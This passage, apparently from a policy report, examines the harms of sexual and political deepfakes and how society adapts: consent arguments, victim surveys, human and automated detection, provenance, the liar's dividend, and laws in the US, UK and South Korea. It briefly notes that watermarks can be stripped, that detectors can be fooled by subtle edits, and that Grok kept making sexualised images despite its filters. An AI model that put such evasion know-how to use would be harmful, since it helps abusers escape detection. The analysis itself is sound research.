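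She answers by separating the act shown in a picture from the making of the picture. If a landlord hides a camera in a holiday flat and films a couple having sex, they have consented to the sex but not to being filmed, so the filming wrongs them. Making a sexual image of somebody therefore needs its own consent. She still has to show that a deepfake is an image *of* the woman whose face it uses, even though it does not record anything that woman did.

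Benn thinks an image can be "of us" in two ways. It can look like us, so that others identify us in it, or it can have a material connection to us, as a photograph does because light from our bodies produced it. Likeness alone may not be enough. If an ant crawling over sand happens to trace a recognisable Winston Churchill, it has not drawn him. A material connection can be enough without likeness, since a blurred photograph of your feet is still a photograph of you. Most deepfakes have both, because somebody made them from photographs of the person and wanted viewers to recognise her.

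An edited photograph of someone is still a picture of them. Victorian studios routinely slimmed their sitters' waists and removed their freckles, and phones now apply filters before saving a picture. At some point too little of the photograph is left for this to hold, for instance if an artist takes one pixel of your skin colour for a painting, but a face swap takes far more than that. Editing can, however, turn an innocent photograph into pornography, which requires consent that the original did not.

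If Benn is right, the woman has a complaint as soon as someone makes the image, before anyone has viewed it or formed a belief about her. Her complaint remains valid even if everyone knows that images can be faked, just as knowing that burglary is easy does not give anyone permission to enter a house.

Her argument shows that the maker wrongs the woman, but not how much worse her life becomes. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) illustrates the difference with a case from the philosopher Carl Öhman. A man makes a pornographic deepfake of a woman for himself alone, with technology that guarantees that she will never find out and that nobody else will ever see it. Kirkpatrick holds that the man still wrongs her because he takes over her authority to decide what others do with her image, and compares him to a trespasser who damages nothing.

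Kirkpatrick admits that intuitions about the secret deepfake are divided and that he has no way to persuade readers who see it as an extension of private fantasy. Anyone assessing how well society can adapt can set the case aside because, as described, it involves no harm that adaptation could reduce, and real deepfakes may not stay hidden.

### Doubts about privacy and consent

Three scholars who condemn deepfakes roughly accept Wells's third premise but reject his conclusion. In DT Next's *Moral Harm*, the bioethicist Koplin and the health law scholar Bhatia accept that a fake nude does not violate privacy in the strict sense. A generator fills in a body from general patterns or existing footage, so the image reveals nothing about the depicted woman's body or sexual history. Benn agrees that the picture only simulates an intrusion. Koplin and Bhatia base their objection on the severe distress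 of people who discover that others have viewed such pictures.

Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, makes a more radical challenge. He argues that lack of consent cannot fully explain what is wrong with deepfake porn, because hardly anyone would mind a deepfake of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, eating an apple, even though she hadn't consented to it. He concludes that sex must be what makes the pornographic version worse. But many people see nothing wrong with selling sexual videos of oneself on a site such as OnlyFans, usually on the grounds that sex is no big deal. Räsänen asks why, if that is so, Meloni should be so upset by a video of sex that never took place.

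The dilemma seems weaker than he thinks. Taking a kidney without consent is a terrible crime because a kidney matters so much, but that doesn't make it wrong to donate one. Sex can likewise matter a great deal without any duty to keep it private. The deciding factor may be whether the person herself chooses, as she can on OnlyFans but not when someone makes a deepfake of her without her consent.

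Räsänen's paper is more useful when he imagines a society in which pornographic fakes damage nobody's reputation, much like the one Wells hopes to bring about. If reputation were the whole problem, making such videos there would be no worse than making the one with the apple. Räsänen believes most people would still call it wrong. But he also says nobody knows how much of the harm comes from the images themselves and how much from the taboo around sex. Wells's proposal would at least reduce the harm from the taboo.

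### What victims and young people report

When Thorn asked young people why deepfake nudes are harmful, the most common answers were emotional and psychological effects (31%), damage to reputation (30%), and people's belief that the images are real (25%). Another 9% mentioned bullying and harassment, and 5% mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Respondents could give several reasons, so the shares overlap, but the answers suggest that belief and reputation account for much of what they fear.

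Some respondents agree with Wells outright. A 16-year-old girl wrote that once everyone knows a picture is a deepfake, "all feelings of panic and fear are gone," though she still called it a little stressful. Of the whole sample, 9% saw no harm to the person shown and 7% said it depended. When Thorn asked these respondents what would make them more likely to see harm, the most common answer, given by 40%, was viewers believing the image was real.

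Nearly all of these people were imagining the experience. The 82 respondents who said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, 6% of the weighted sample, behaved differently from how the others expected to behave.

| Response to a deepfake nude of oneself | Others who said they would do this | Victims who did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell a parent or trusted relative | 62% | 34% |
| Report it to the app or platform | 57% | 35% |
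| Report it to the police | 53% | 21% |
| Report it to the school | 42% | 23% |
| Ignore it | 11% | 23% |

A follower of Wells might say that more of the victims dismissed the experience because they found it less serious than others imagine. Shame would also produce these figures, and Thorn cites earlier research in which shame kept victims of image abuse silent. The teenage victims did not treat the matter as trivial. About three-quarters of the 45 told somebody offline, compared with 46% of teenagers in an earlier Thorn study of online sexual approaches in general. The samples are too small and too different to settle the question.

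Women in public life describe more lasting effects. Euronews (2026) reports on a late-2025 UN Women survey of more than 640 female journalists, activists and human rights defenders from 119 countries. Six per cent had been targeted with deepfakes or manipulated images, and 12% had had personal images shared without their consent. According to MedBound Times, 24% had experienced anxiety or depression linked to online violence, 13% reported being diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, and 41% censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse. These last three figures cover every kind of online violence, and only about 40 of the women had faced deepfakes or manipulated images, so the survey cannot show how much of the self-censorship was caused by fakes.

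Children's cases can be worse in a way that Wells's argument does not cover. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports that some offenders use AI to alter or multiply real pictures of abuse, including pictures of children who have since been rescued. Such an image does reveal something, because the abuse happened. The paper predicts that the known effects of circulating abuse pictures, such as shame, anxiety and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, will continue when the new versions are partly synthetic. It adds that these versions may distort victims' memories of the abuse.

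### Fakes and authentic images compared

If Wells is right, a known fake should hurt much less than an authentic leak. Opinions on this vary widely. In a 2024 study by the British charity Internet Matters, summarised in Proto Thema's *The normalization of digital sexism* (2025), 55% of teenagers thought abuse with nude deepfakes was worse than abuse with real images, while 12% disagreed. A victim of a fake may feel that she could not have prevented it, because she never posed for anything. By contrast, most respondents in a British survey reported by the technology news site DIGIT thought being the victim of a sexual deepfake was less harmful than being the victim of other offences on a list that included phone theft and scams.

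Those British adults were already partway to Wells's shrug. But DIGIT also cites earlier studies in which deepfake victims, and people who work with victims, described many of the same psychological effects that victims of sexual harassment and assault experience. If both findings are right, the people in these images can keep suffering even after the public stops taking the images seriously.

None of these sources directly measures the difference that Wells's argument is about. Opinion polls record what people imagine, and the studies of victims that DIGIT cites compare deepfakes with physical offences, not with leaked photographs. Surveys that cover several kinds of image abuse could come closer. For example, *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) describes a 2023 multi-country survey that asked adults about intimate images taken, created or shared without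 consent, and about threats to share them. But the people whom fakers target may differ from those whose private pictures leak. A proper test would compare victims of fakes whose acquaintances believed the image with similar victims whose acquaintances did not.

### What a weaker stigma could remove

Wells's proposal would be most useful for protecting jobs and reputations. An employer who assumes that any nude picture of an applicant is fake, and knows his customers assume the same, has no reason to reject her because of one. She would not need to prove that the picture is fake, which is often impossible.

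Victims of authentic leaks would gain too, because they could say that the picture was fake. On the earlier figures, viewers would think a victim's picture 5% likely to be authentic instead of 95%. This protection is weaker if the picture shows a tattoo or a bedroom that acquaintances recognise. It is also unpleasant, because it depends on 19 other women having had fakes made of them for every woman whose picture is authentic.

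Blackmail would become less effective. Thorn notes that some offenders fabricate a nude picture and threaten to release it unless the victim does what they want. The threat works only if she fears the release more than the demand, and she would fear it less if she were confident that her family and classmates would ignore the picture. A frightened 13-year-old may lack that confidence, even if it would be justified.

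So far the stigma has not faded among young Americans. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) reports a survey of 1,003 people aged 9 to 17 in late 2025, when undressing apps had been in the news for years. Twenty-two per cent blamed the victim when somebody's nude pictures leaked, though the report elsewhere gives the share as one in three. Fear of shame and judgement had grown as a reason for not telling anyone about an online sexual experience. The proposal may take decades to work, as the new rules of the street did, which would be too late to protect today's teenagers.

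Even if no viewer believed the image was real, the person shown would still feel the shock of seeing themselves in it, know that somebody wanted it, and not have consented to it. Most bullying would also continue, because it needs an audience to laugh at the image, not to believe it. The young people who told Thorn why they had made a deepfake nude mentioned revenge, a dare, curiosity and arousal, and none of these motives requires anyone to think the image is real.

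Widespread indifference to sexual deepfakes might even encourage perpetrators. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 7,000 people in Australia, Britain and the United States. In the survey, 3.2% said they had made, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes, and 18% said they had deliberately looked at them. Many of the perpetrators evidently already thought the matter trivial. If everyone else agreed with them, fewer victims might complain, and the milder judgements that come with repeated exposure would also tend to encourage perpetrators.

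However, Wells's premises do not require people to excuse the maker. People can refuse to think less of a woman because a fake image reveals nothing about her, without thinking any better of the man who made it. Schools could teach pupils to ignore what such a picture seems to show and to report whoever sent it. This would keep most of the protection for jobs and reputations, and no one would have to tell victims that nothing has happened to them.

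## Can a public that expects fakes still find out what is true?

A woman's colleagues can protect her by ignoring any nude picture of her, whether or not it is authentic. News is different because the truth matters. If voters ignore a video that appears to show a minister taking a bribe, they will spare an innocent minister but will also keep a corrupt one in office.

The norm proposed for news is therefore that people stop treating a recording as proof in itself and ask who vouches for it, which takes more effort than shrugging it off. They already treat writing this way. Anybody can type a quotation and attribute it to a minister, so readers believe a quotation because a newspaper with a reputation to lose has printed it, or because several reporters who were in the room agree. A video would likewise be as credible as the person or organisation behind it.

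This works only if people can tell who the source is, and AI can fake sources too. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) quotes users of Sora, OpenAI's app for AI video, who suspected that other commenters were bots. A national broadcaster is more likely to be believed despite such suspicion than an unknown witness with a phone, who may have the only footage.

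An organisation can sometimes inspect what a picture claims to show instead of judging the picture itself. After a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, someone posted an AI-made image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped the trains until inspectors had done safety checks, and 32 services ran late, as Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues recount in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026). The fake still caused disruption, but nobody had to judge it by eye. Voters can't check what happened in a private meeting this way.

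### Discernment and general scepticism

Discernment means trusting true items more than false ones, whereas general scepticism means trusting everything less. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a woman watches 100 genuine clips and 100 fakes, and then becomes either more sceptical or more discerning.

| | Genuine clips believed | Fakes believed | Gap | Mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
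| At first | 80 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| More sceptical | 60 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| More discerning | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

Belief in fakes halves in both cases, so a campaign that measured only this would report the same success in each. But when she becomes more sceptical, she makes as many mistakes as before, because she believes 20 fewer fakes but rejects 20 more genuine clips. The same change does more harm where fakes are rare. With 900 genuine clips and 100 fakes, it would raise her mistakes from 220 to 380.

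Most people are only modestly good at telling current AI video from real footage. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults short, silent clips of everyday scenes. Half were genuine, and the rest came from Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants believed 63.5% of the genuine clips and 38.5% of the AI ones, a gap of 25 points. They did not lean towards either answer overall, which suggests that their mistakes came from difficulty telling the clips apart rather than from general trust or suspicion.

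Many also overestimated their accuracy. The lowest-scoring quarter expected to get 59% right but got 45%. Overconfident people were more willing to share the clips, though this correlation does not show that overconfidence causes sharing.

Viewers can also mistake genuine footage for fakes. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 viewers recognised only 43% of the clips that AI had made from written descriptions, and mistook about half of the genuine nature scenes for AI. Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that viewers were biased towards suspecting AI, but their averages don't support this, since they imply that viewers answered "AI" slightly less than half the time.

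Fakes from the best generators are even harder to spot. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers to judge clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. The reviewers recognised 68.6% of the fakes from open-source generators, 52.9% of those from closed generators, and 40.7% of those from the closed model Seedance 2.0. These results are a good reason to teach people about sources instead of telling them to look harder.

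### Lessons, warnings and inoculation

Most of the lessons researchers have tested nevertheless teach people to look more closely, and nearly all of the better trials use still images. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons with no lesson in an experiment on 1,200 Americans, then repeated the experiment with 600 more. Explaining how image generators work and giving people practice with feedback did not reliably help. The other three lessons taught people to spot errors such as missing fingers.

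| Lesson | Fakes recognised, first study | Genuine images recognised, first study | Fakes recognised, repeat | Genuine images recognised, repeat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 68.5% | 83.3% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| Tips with example pictures | 74.3% | 80.0% | 81.1% | 83.1% |
| Spot-the-error game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% | 74.8% |

Tips with example pictures worked best. The game's players seemed much like the hypothetical sceptic. In the repeat study, their recognition rate was 9 points higher for fakes and 8.5 points lower for genuine images.

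Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not generally make people more sceptical, but their statistical tests were too imprecise to show this. In the first study, the results for the picture lesson were compatible with a loss of up to 9 points on genuine images.

Even a small loss could matter, because fakes may be far rarer in ordinary life than in the test, where they made up two-thirds of the images. If 10 of every 1,000 pictures someone sees are fake, then at the first study's rates the picture lesson would help her spot about one more fake and lead her to reject about 40 more genuine pictures. At the repeat study's rates, she would reject only two more genuine pictures. The benefit also fades. After two weeks it was no longer statistically significant in the first study, but in the repeat the picture lesson still had a significant benefit.

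A longer lesson may help people spot fakes without making them doubt genuine images. Kamali and colleagues tested 32 American intelligence analysts before and after an expert spent 30 minutes showing them AI-made and genuine images. The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because their accuracy on genuine images rose by 14 points. The expert had warned them against relying on any single clue, which may have helped. With so few analysts, the true gain on genuine images could be between about 1 and 28 points, and the second test came straight after the lesson, so it didn't measure whether the gain lasts. Earlier training on AI-made faces had mostly made people worse at recognising genuine ones. In one study, it raised accuracy on fakes by nearly 20 points but lowered accuracy on genuine faces by 5.

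Lessons in spotting visible errors also go out of date as generators stop making those errors. Advice about checking sources should last longer, but the evidence for it is mixed. Kamali and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' discernment by 26.5% at first, but the improvement did not last. They also cite research in which people who searched online to check a false story sometimes became more inclined to believe it.

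General warnings about deepfakes can do harm. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found in 2022 that such warnings did not help people spot manipulated political videos, and made them more likely to call genuine ones fake. A warning that a particular video is fake does not remove all of the video's influence, even on viewers who accept the warning.

Inoculation is a more specific kind of warning. It shows people a weakened example of a manipulative technique and explains how it works before they encounter it for real. Geissler and colleagues describe research in which an inoculation game made misinformation less credible without reducing trust in accurate information. However, most such research concerns text, and knowing propaganda tactics does not help people recognise a synthetic face.

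In March 2022, a fake video showed President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. The government had warned about two weeks earlier that Russia might release such a video, and Zelenskyy quickly responded with a real video of himself. Ukrainians therefore knew which lie to expect and where to check it. Few people targeted by a fake can reach as many people as a president can, and governments can rarely predict a fake so precisely.

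### The liar's dividend

When the public expects fakes, guilty people can also more easily dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. They saw that teaching the public about deepfakes would increase it, since the excuse works only on people who know that recordings can be faked. In 2025, President Trump dismissed a video from the White House as the work of AI, although his own staff had already confirmed that it was genuine, as Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues recount in *CivicBench* (2026).

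In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) used five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022 to test whether the excuse works. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each main party, had said something insulting or embarrassing. Most read about it, but in two experiments some watched the video instead.

In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented statement in which he called the story false or the video a deepfake. In one version he stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays, and in another he blamed his opponents. Participants were asked whether they would support him, defend him, vote for him and donate to him.

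Politicians gained support by claiming that written reports about them were false. Stressing uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21, which are small to medium effects by the standards of political psychology. In the first experiment, 44% of participants opposed the politician when he stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when he claimed the story was false. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less hostile.

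The excuse mostly failed against video. Only one of four comparisons showed a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, when politicians blamed their opponents in November 2022. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in early 2021. Schiff and colleagues suggest that this familiarity may explain the gain, but the elections held that month or differences between the samples could also explain it.

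These results weaken the case for the proposed norm. Video protected the truth in these experiments because people still treated it as proof. Under the norm, they would treat it more like text, and liars did well against text reports. Video generators have also improved greatly since 2022, so the protection may already be weaker. However, the researchers deliberately removed most signs of which news organisation was reporting the scandal, so participants lacked the information they would use under the norm. In another experiment by the same team, a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain. A public that relies on good sources may therefore be harder to fool than these results suggest.

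The excuse may also depend less on deepfakes than its name implies. In the one experiment that compared the three responses, politicians who claimed misinformation gained more support than those who apologised, but not significantly more than those who simply denied the story, which politicians have always been able to do. A single false claim of misinformation also did not lower trust in the media compared with silence, though only 23% to 33% of participants who saw no response trusted the media to begin with.

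People may also accept the excuse when it suits them. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, describes commenters who worked hard to reconcile a social media post with what they already believed. It adds that people with little experience of AI may overestimate it, and so dismiss a recording because they assume AI can simulate anything.

### Signed records of origin

Content provenance gives an honest photographer a way to answer the claim that her picture is fake. It attaches a signed record to the file, showing where the picture came from and how people have edited it. The camera calculates a short digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the picture, and signs that fingerprint with a secret key stored inside the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Editing software or a news organisation can add its own signed entries to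 the record.

A valid signature shows that the file came from a particular device or organisation and that nobody has secretly changed it since, but not that the scene was real. A camera will sign a photograph of a deepfake displayed on a screen. The viewer still has to decide whether to trust the signer, so provenance supports the norm of relying on sources but cannot replace it.

Most cameras in use do not yet sign the photographs they take. Google's Pixel 10 phones do, under a standard called C2PA that Adobe and Microsoft also support. Governments have begun to require marks on fakes instead. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that since February 2026 India has required online platforms and other intermediaries to label synthetic material and embed permanent markers of its origin. Since August 2026, the European Union has required anyone who uses AI to make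 a deepfake to disclose it, with an exception for obvious art and satire. Cakiroglu and colleagues find that some platforms label AI videos, though inconsistently. Commercial generators mark their output, but the open generators in their study do not, and a user can remove one open image generator's watermark by editing a single line of code.

At present, therefore, a missing signature doesn't show that a file is fake. Suppose cameras sign 5% of genuine photographs and nobody manages to sign a fake. Among 1,000 genuine photographs and 1,000 fakes, 950 genuine ones and all the fakes are unsigned, so an unsigned picture is 51% likely to be fake, barely above the 50% for any picture in the collection. If cameras signed 90% of genuine photographs, the figure would be 91%. A missing signature would be useful evidence if nearly all genuine photographs were signed, but it would also cast suspicion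 on a witness with an old phone, or a dissident who removed the signature to hide her identity.

Bernardi and colleagues class provenance and AI detectors as adaptation, but not the watermarks that AI companies add to their own output. But detectors and cameras that sign their images are still technology that engineers have to build and maintain, so the public cannot find out what is true just by changing its habits.

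### What detectors get wrong

An AI detector is a program trained on genuine and generated files to recognise statistical differences that people may not see. It scores each new file and flags it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files.

Cakiroglu and colleagues tested published detectors on 10,800 AI-made clips of invented politicians and 2,632 genuine clips of speeches, briefings, legislatures and protests. They mainly measured the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random genuine clip, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. The published detectors scored between 0.448 and 0.781. They also flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of the genuine clips, although their thresholds were meant to flag 5%. The team's own detector scored 0.941 but flagged 8% of the genuine clips.

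If most clips are genuine, such error rates produce many false alarms. Among 1,000 political videos of which 50 are fake, an 8% false alarm rate would flag 76 genuine ones. Even if the detector caught every fake, most of the videos it flagged would be genuine, and a guilty politician could cite a false alarm as evidence that a real video is fake. Whoever uploads a video can also alter it imperceptibly so that many detectors pass a fake or flag a genuine clip.

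Ordinary sharing also makes fakes harder to detect. Liang and colleagues simulated how clips circulate on social media and tested detectors built on AI models that can interpret video. The share of fakes these detectors caught fell from an average of 46.0% to 1.4%. A newsroom with the original file may find a detector useful as one clue among several, but a viewer who receives a reshared copy should give the result little weight.

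### Deepfakes in elections

Sceptics argue that deepfakes did less damage to the 2024 elections than many people expected. Kapoor and Narayanan, who want society to rely mainly on defences outside the model, examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world, collected by the magazine WIRED. Half the cases involved no intent to deceive. They judged that most of the deceptive material would have been cheap to make without AI, for example with ordinary editing software. They concluded that demand for misinformation matters more than supply, since people mostly accept false stories that fit what they already believe.

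Some deceptive cases still needed a response. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that police complaints followed fake videos in India in which two film actors appeared to endorse a party. During Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake video announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. It evidently did not ruin her campaign, since she won by a wide margin days later. But her win is weak evidence of what the same fake could do on the eve of a close vote, when there is less time to correct it.

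Counting cases does not show how many votes they changed. The 78 cases include only those that journalists found, and they predate Sora 2 and Veo 3. Cakiroglu and colleagues used a database of 1,059 political deepfake videos, which shows that such videos are common. In experiments, politicians lost support even among viewers who suspected a fake, which suggests that some effect on votes is likely, though no rival campaign answered the video in the laboratory.

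A count of fakes also leaves out the damage that doubt causes. Schiff and colleagues note that when a video in Gabon showed the president in good health, a claim that it was a deepfake helped provoke a failed military coup. If the video was genuine, a count of deepfakes would not include it.

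## How quickly do laws and institutions adjust?

People can choose to distrust a video, but they depend on legislatures, regulators and companies to make a website delete a fake nude or a bank return stolen money. These institutions took fifteen years to give New Yorkers even a narrow protection against the misuse of their portraits. Sexual deepfakes, cloned voices and chatbots that write essays have been publicly available long enough to compare how quickly institutions responded and whether the harm fell afterward.

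### From Reddit to the Take It Down Act

In December 2017, members of a group on the forum site Reddit used a face-swapping program to make dozens of fake nudes of famous women. According to Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian's *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Reddit banned the group two months later, when it had more than 90,000 subscribers, and many of them moved to a new site called MrDeepfakes.

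American states passed laws on intimate deepfakes before Congress did, but some of those laws are unclear. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 of them. Several make it a crime to "create" such an image without specifying whether the creator is the user, the app or the company that trained the model.

President Trump signed the federal Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, making it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is authentic or AI-made. The ban took effect at once, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, but platforms had a year to prepare for their own duties. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The ban came almost seven and a half years after the Reddit pictures, and the removal duty almost eight and a half.

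The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty, and each violation can cost a company up to $53,088. The FTC opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests. Its staff also sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which undress people in photographs, objecting that the companies gave victims no way to request removal. Staff did not order the companies to stop producing the images, because the Act regulates publication but not the software.

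Minnesota has tried to ban AI nudifier apps, and Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block the law as unconstitutional. Techdirt, a technology blog with strong views on free speech, thinks such apps deserve social shunning but expects the ban to fail because it is far too broad. San Francisco's city attorney has sued the apps' operators instead. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that he sued those behind 16 websites in August 2024 and that his lawsuits covered 22 nudifiers by February 2026.

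### After MrDeepfakes closed

The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, which made it almost certain to become law. A week later MrDeepfakes shut down, saying that a critical service provider had withdrawn permanently. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines how these events affected three other sites, using weekly data from November 2024 to September 2025.

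For each deepfake section of a site, they built a "synthetic control", a mix of the site's other pornographic sections, weighted so that its activity matched the deepfake section's before the House vote. The mix served as a forecast of the deepfake section's activity without the law and the closure. If the law and the closure had deterred people, activity in the deepfake sections should have fallen below the forecast, but in the clearest results, activity was higher than forecast.

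| Section | Measure | Average weekly difference from forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Website A, deepfakes | New posts | +737 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New posts | +103 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 |
| 4chan, adult requests | New posts | +3,294 |

Two other sections of Website B, for celebrities and for fakes in general, showed no significant change. On 4chan, 86% of 1,000 sampled opening posts asked someone to make a sexual fake. Most seemed to be about private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

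Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved elsewhere and grew. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over its life, by an earlier count, or fewer than 200 a week on average, so its former users could hardly account for all the extra posts on Website A alone.

The further claim that the law and the closure caused the increase is less certain. The comparison sections contained mostly ordinary pornography, and AI generators kept improving during 2025, so the AI sections might have outgrown the others without any new law. On Website A, the rise began in mid-March, before the vote and around the time of a British compliance deadline. 4chan was also offline for much of late April. Still, if the law and the closure had sharply reduced deepfakes, there should have been some sign of it on these sites. The study ended eight months before the removal duty began, so it could not test whether 48-hour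 removal works.

Something similar happened in 2018, when Congress passed two bills against online sex trafficking and two large sites for sex advertisements closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that within months, both the number of such advertisements and visits to offshore sites had risen significantly.

Traffic to the tools has not fallen either. Ten leading nudify sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. Clothoff, one of the ten, received 1.98 million, over twice its earlier monthly average. Advertising helps explain this traffic. Meta promised a crackdown on nudifier ads in June 2025, yet ran more than 25,000 that year. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted at least 4,431 from 4 December onwards.

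A wider search in 2026 found 181 nudify websites with a combined total of more than 40 million unique visitors a month. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) adds that 52.4% of visits to the ten largest came directly, for example from people who typed in the address or had saved it. If search engines and advertisers dropped these sites, newcomers would find them less easily, but this would do little to stop people who already know the address. Removals may have slowed the growth in traffic, but no one has yet found a fall in supply to credit to them.

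### Grok in January 2026

Britain and the European Union have relied more on platforms and national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing fake intimate images. Since March 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has required platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, including intimate image abuse, and to take it down swiftly. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers or internet providers cut off a site. Yet 163 of ISD's 181 websites were reachable from Britain in April 2026, and only two of those checked that users were adults.

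The problem the law had to address became much larger when users of X had Grok create images that undressed women and girls in public replies. Computer Weekly cites an AI Forensics study based on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the week to 1 January 2026. More than half of the images in the study showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of these people appeared to be women.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). By 15 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. The company also blocked users from generating such images where they are illegal and limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers, according to *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, a summary by the law firm RPC.

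The change reached every user of the account about ten days after the regulator's first contact. If Grok's weights had been published, its developer could not have made this change to copies on other people's computers. But Reuters reporters who tested Grok in the following weeks found that it still sometimes produced sexualised images, even when told that the person had not consented. X's location-based ban also depended on each country's criminal law, so the filter was weaker in countries whose legislatures were slow to act.

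The legal process has taken far longer. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) was still open on 14 October, with no provisional finding that X had broken the law. By then Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content, dropping the part about children's access to pornography after X fixed a fault that had let some unverified accounts past the age checks. Ofcom had explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers AI chatbots only in some circumstances. The threat of a fine may well have made X act faster in January, but public anger and the prospect of lawsuits were also pushing it to act.

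Because Grok runs on the company's own servers, the police could also get evidence of how people used it. American police have arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X reported them, according to Techdirt.

British ministers responded to the episode by promising to bring into force an offence of creating intimate deepfakes, which Parliament had passed in 2025. They also confirmed plans to ban nudification tools. In *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*, Burton asks whether such a ban would cover a general-purpose system like Grok.

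### South Korea's two sets of figures

South Korea has prosecuted users of deepfakes as well as makers. Its police began a special crackdown on 28 August 2024, and reports of deepfake sexual crimes rose from 1.85 to 12.66 a day in the first four weeks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*. Deepfakes can hardly have become seven times as common in a month, so most of the increase probably came from more victims coming forward.

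That October, the legislature removed the requirement to prove that the maker of an image intended to distribute it, and made it a crime to possess or view one, according to Asia News Network's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes*. Arrests for online sex crimes of all kinds then rose 47.8% in a year. Officials told The Korea Herald that this was partly because the law now covered more conduct.

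The police count of deepfake sex offences has since fallen, from 1,603 in January to October 2025 to 1,176 in the same months of 2026, according to a Korean newspaper report (김, 2026, *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*). The police credit tougher punishment and a government-wide response.

There is some reason to believe them. Undercover investigations of online sex crime more than tripled over the past year, which should have uncovered more offences, yet the count fell. The police also made buying riskier. After catching one man who sold sexual fakes of people's acquaintances, they arrested 112 men who had sent him photographs to work from. The count is a little rough, though, because the same announcement gives a slightly lower total for a longer period.

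The regulator's figures are less encouraging. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reports that the number of these videos sent to the regulator for review has passed the previous year's figure.

| Year | Videos sent for review |
| --- | --- |
| 2021 | 1,913 |
| 2022 | 3,574 |
| 2023 | 7,187 |
| 2024 | 23,109 |
| 2025 | 15,808 |
| 2026 (January to August) | 17,378 |

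At that pace, 2026 would end at about 26,000, above the 2024 record. The fall in recorded offences and the rise in the regulator's count could both be real. One offender can make hundreds of videos, strangers can repost old ones on new sites, and the regulator counts videos whose makers the police may never identify. More vigilant reporting could also raise the regulator's count, but a fall in recorded offences does little to help a woman whose video keeps reappearing.

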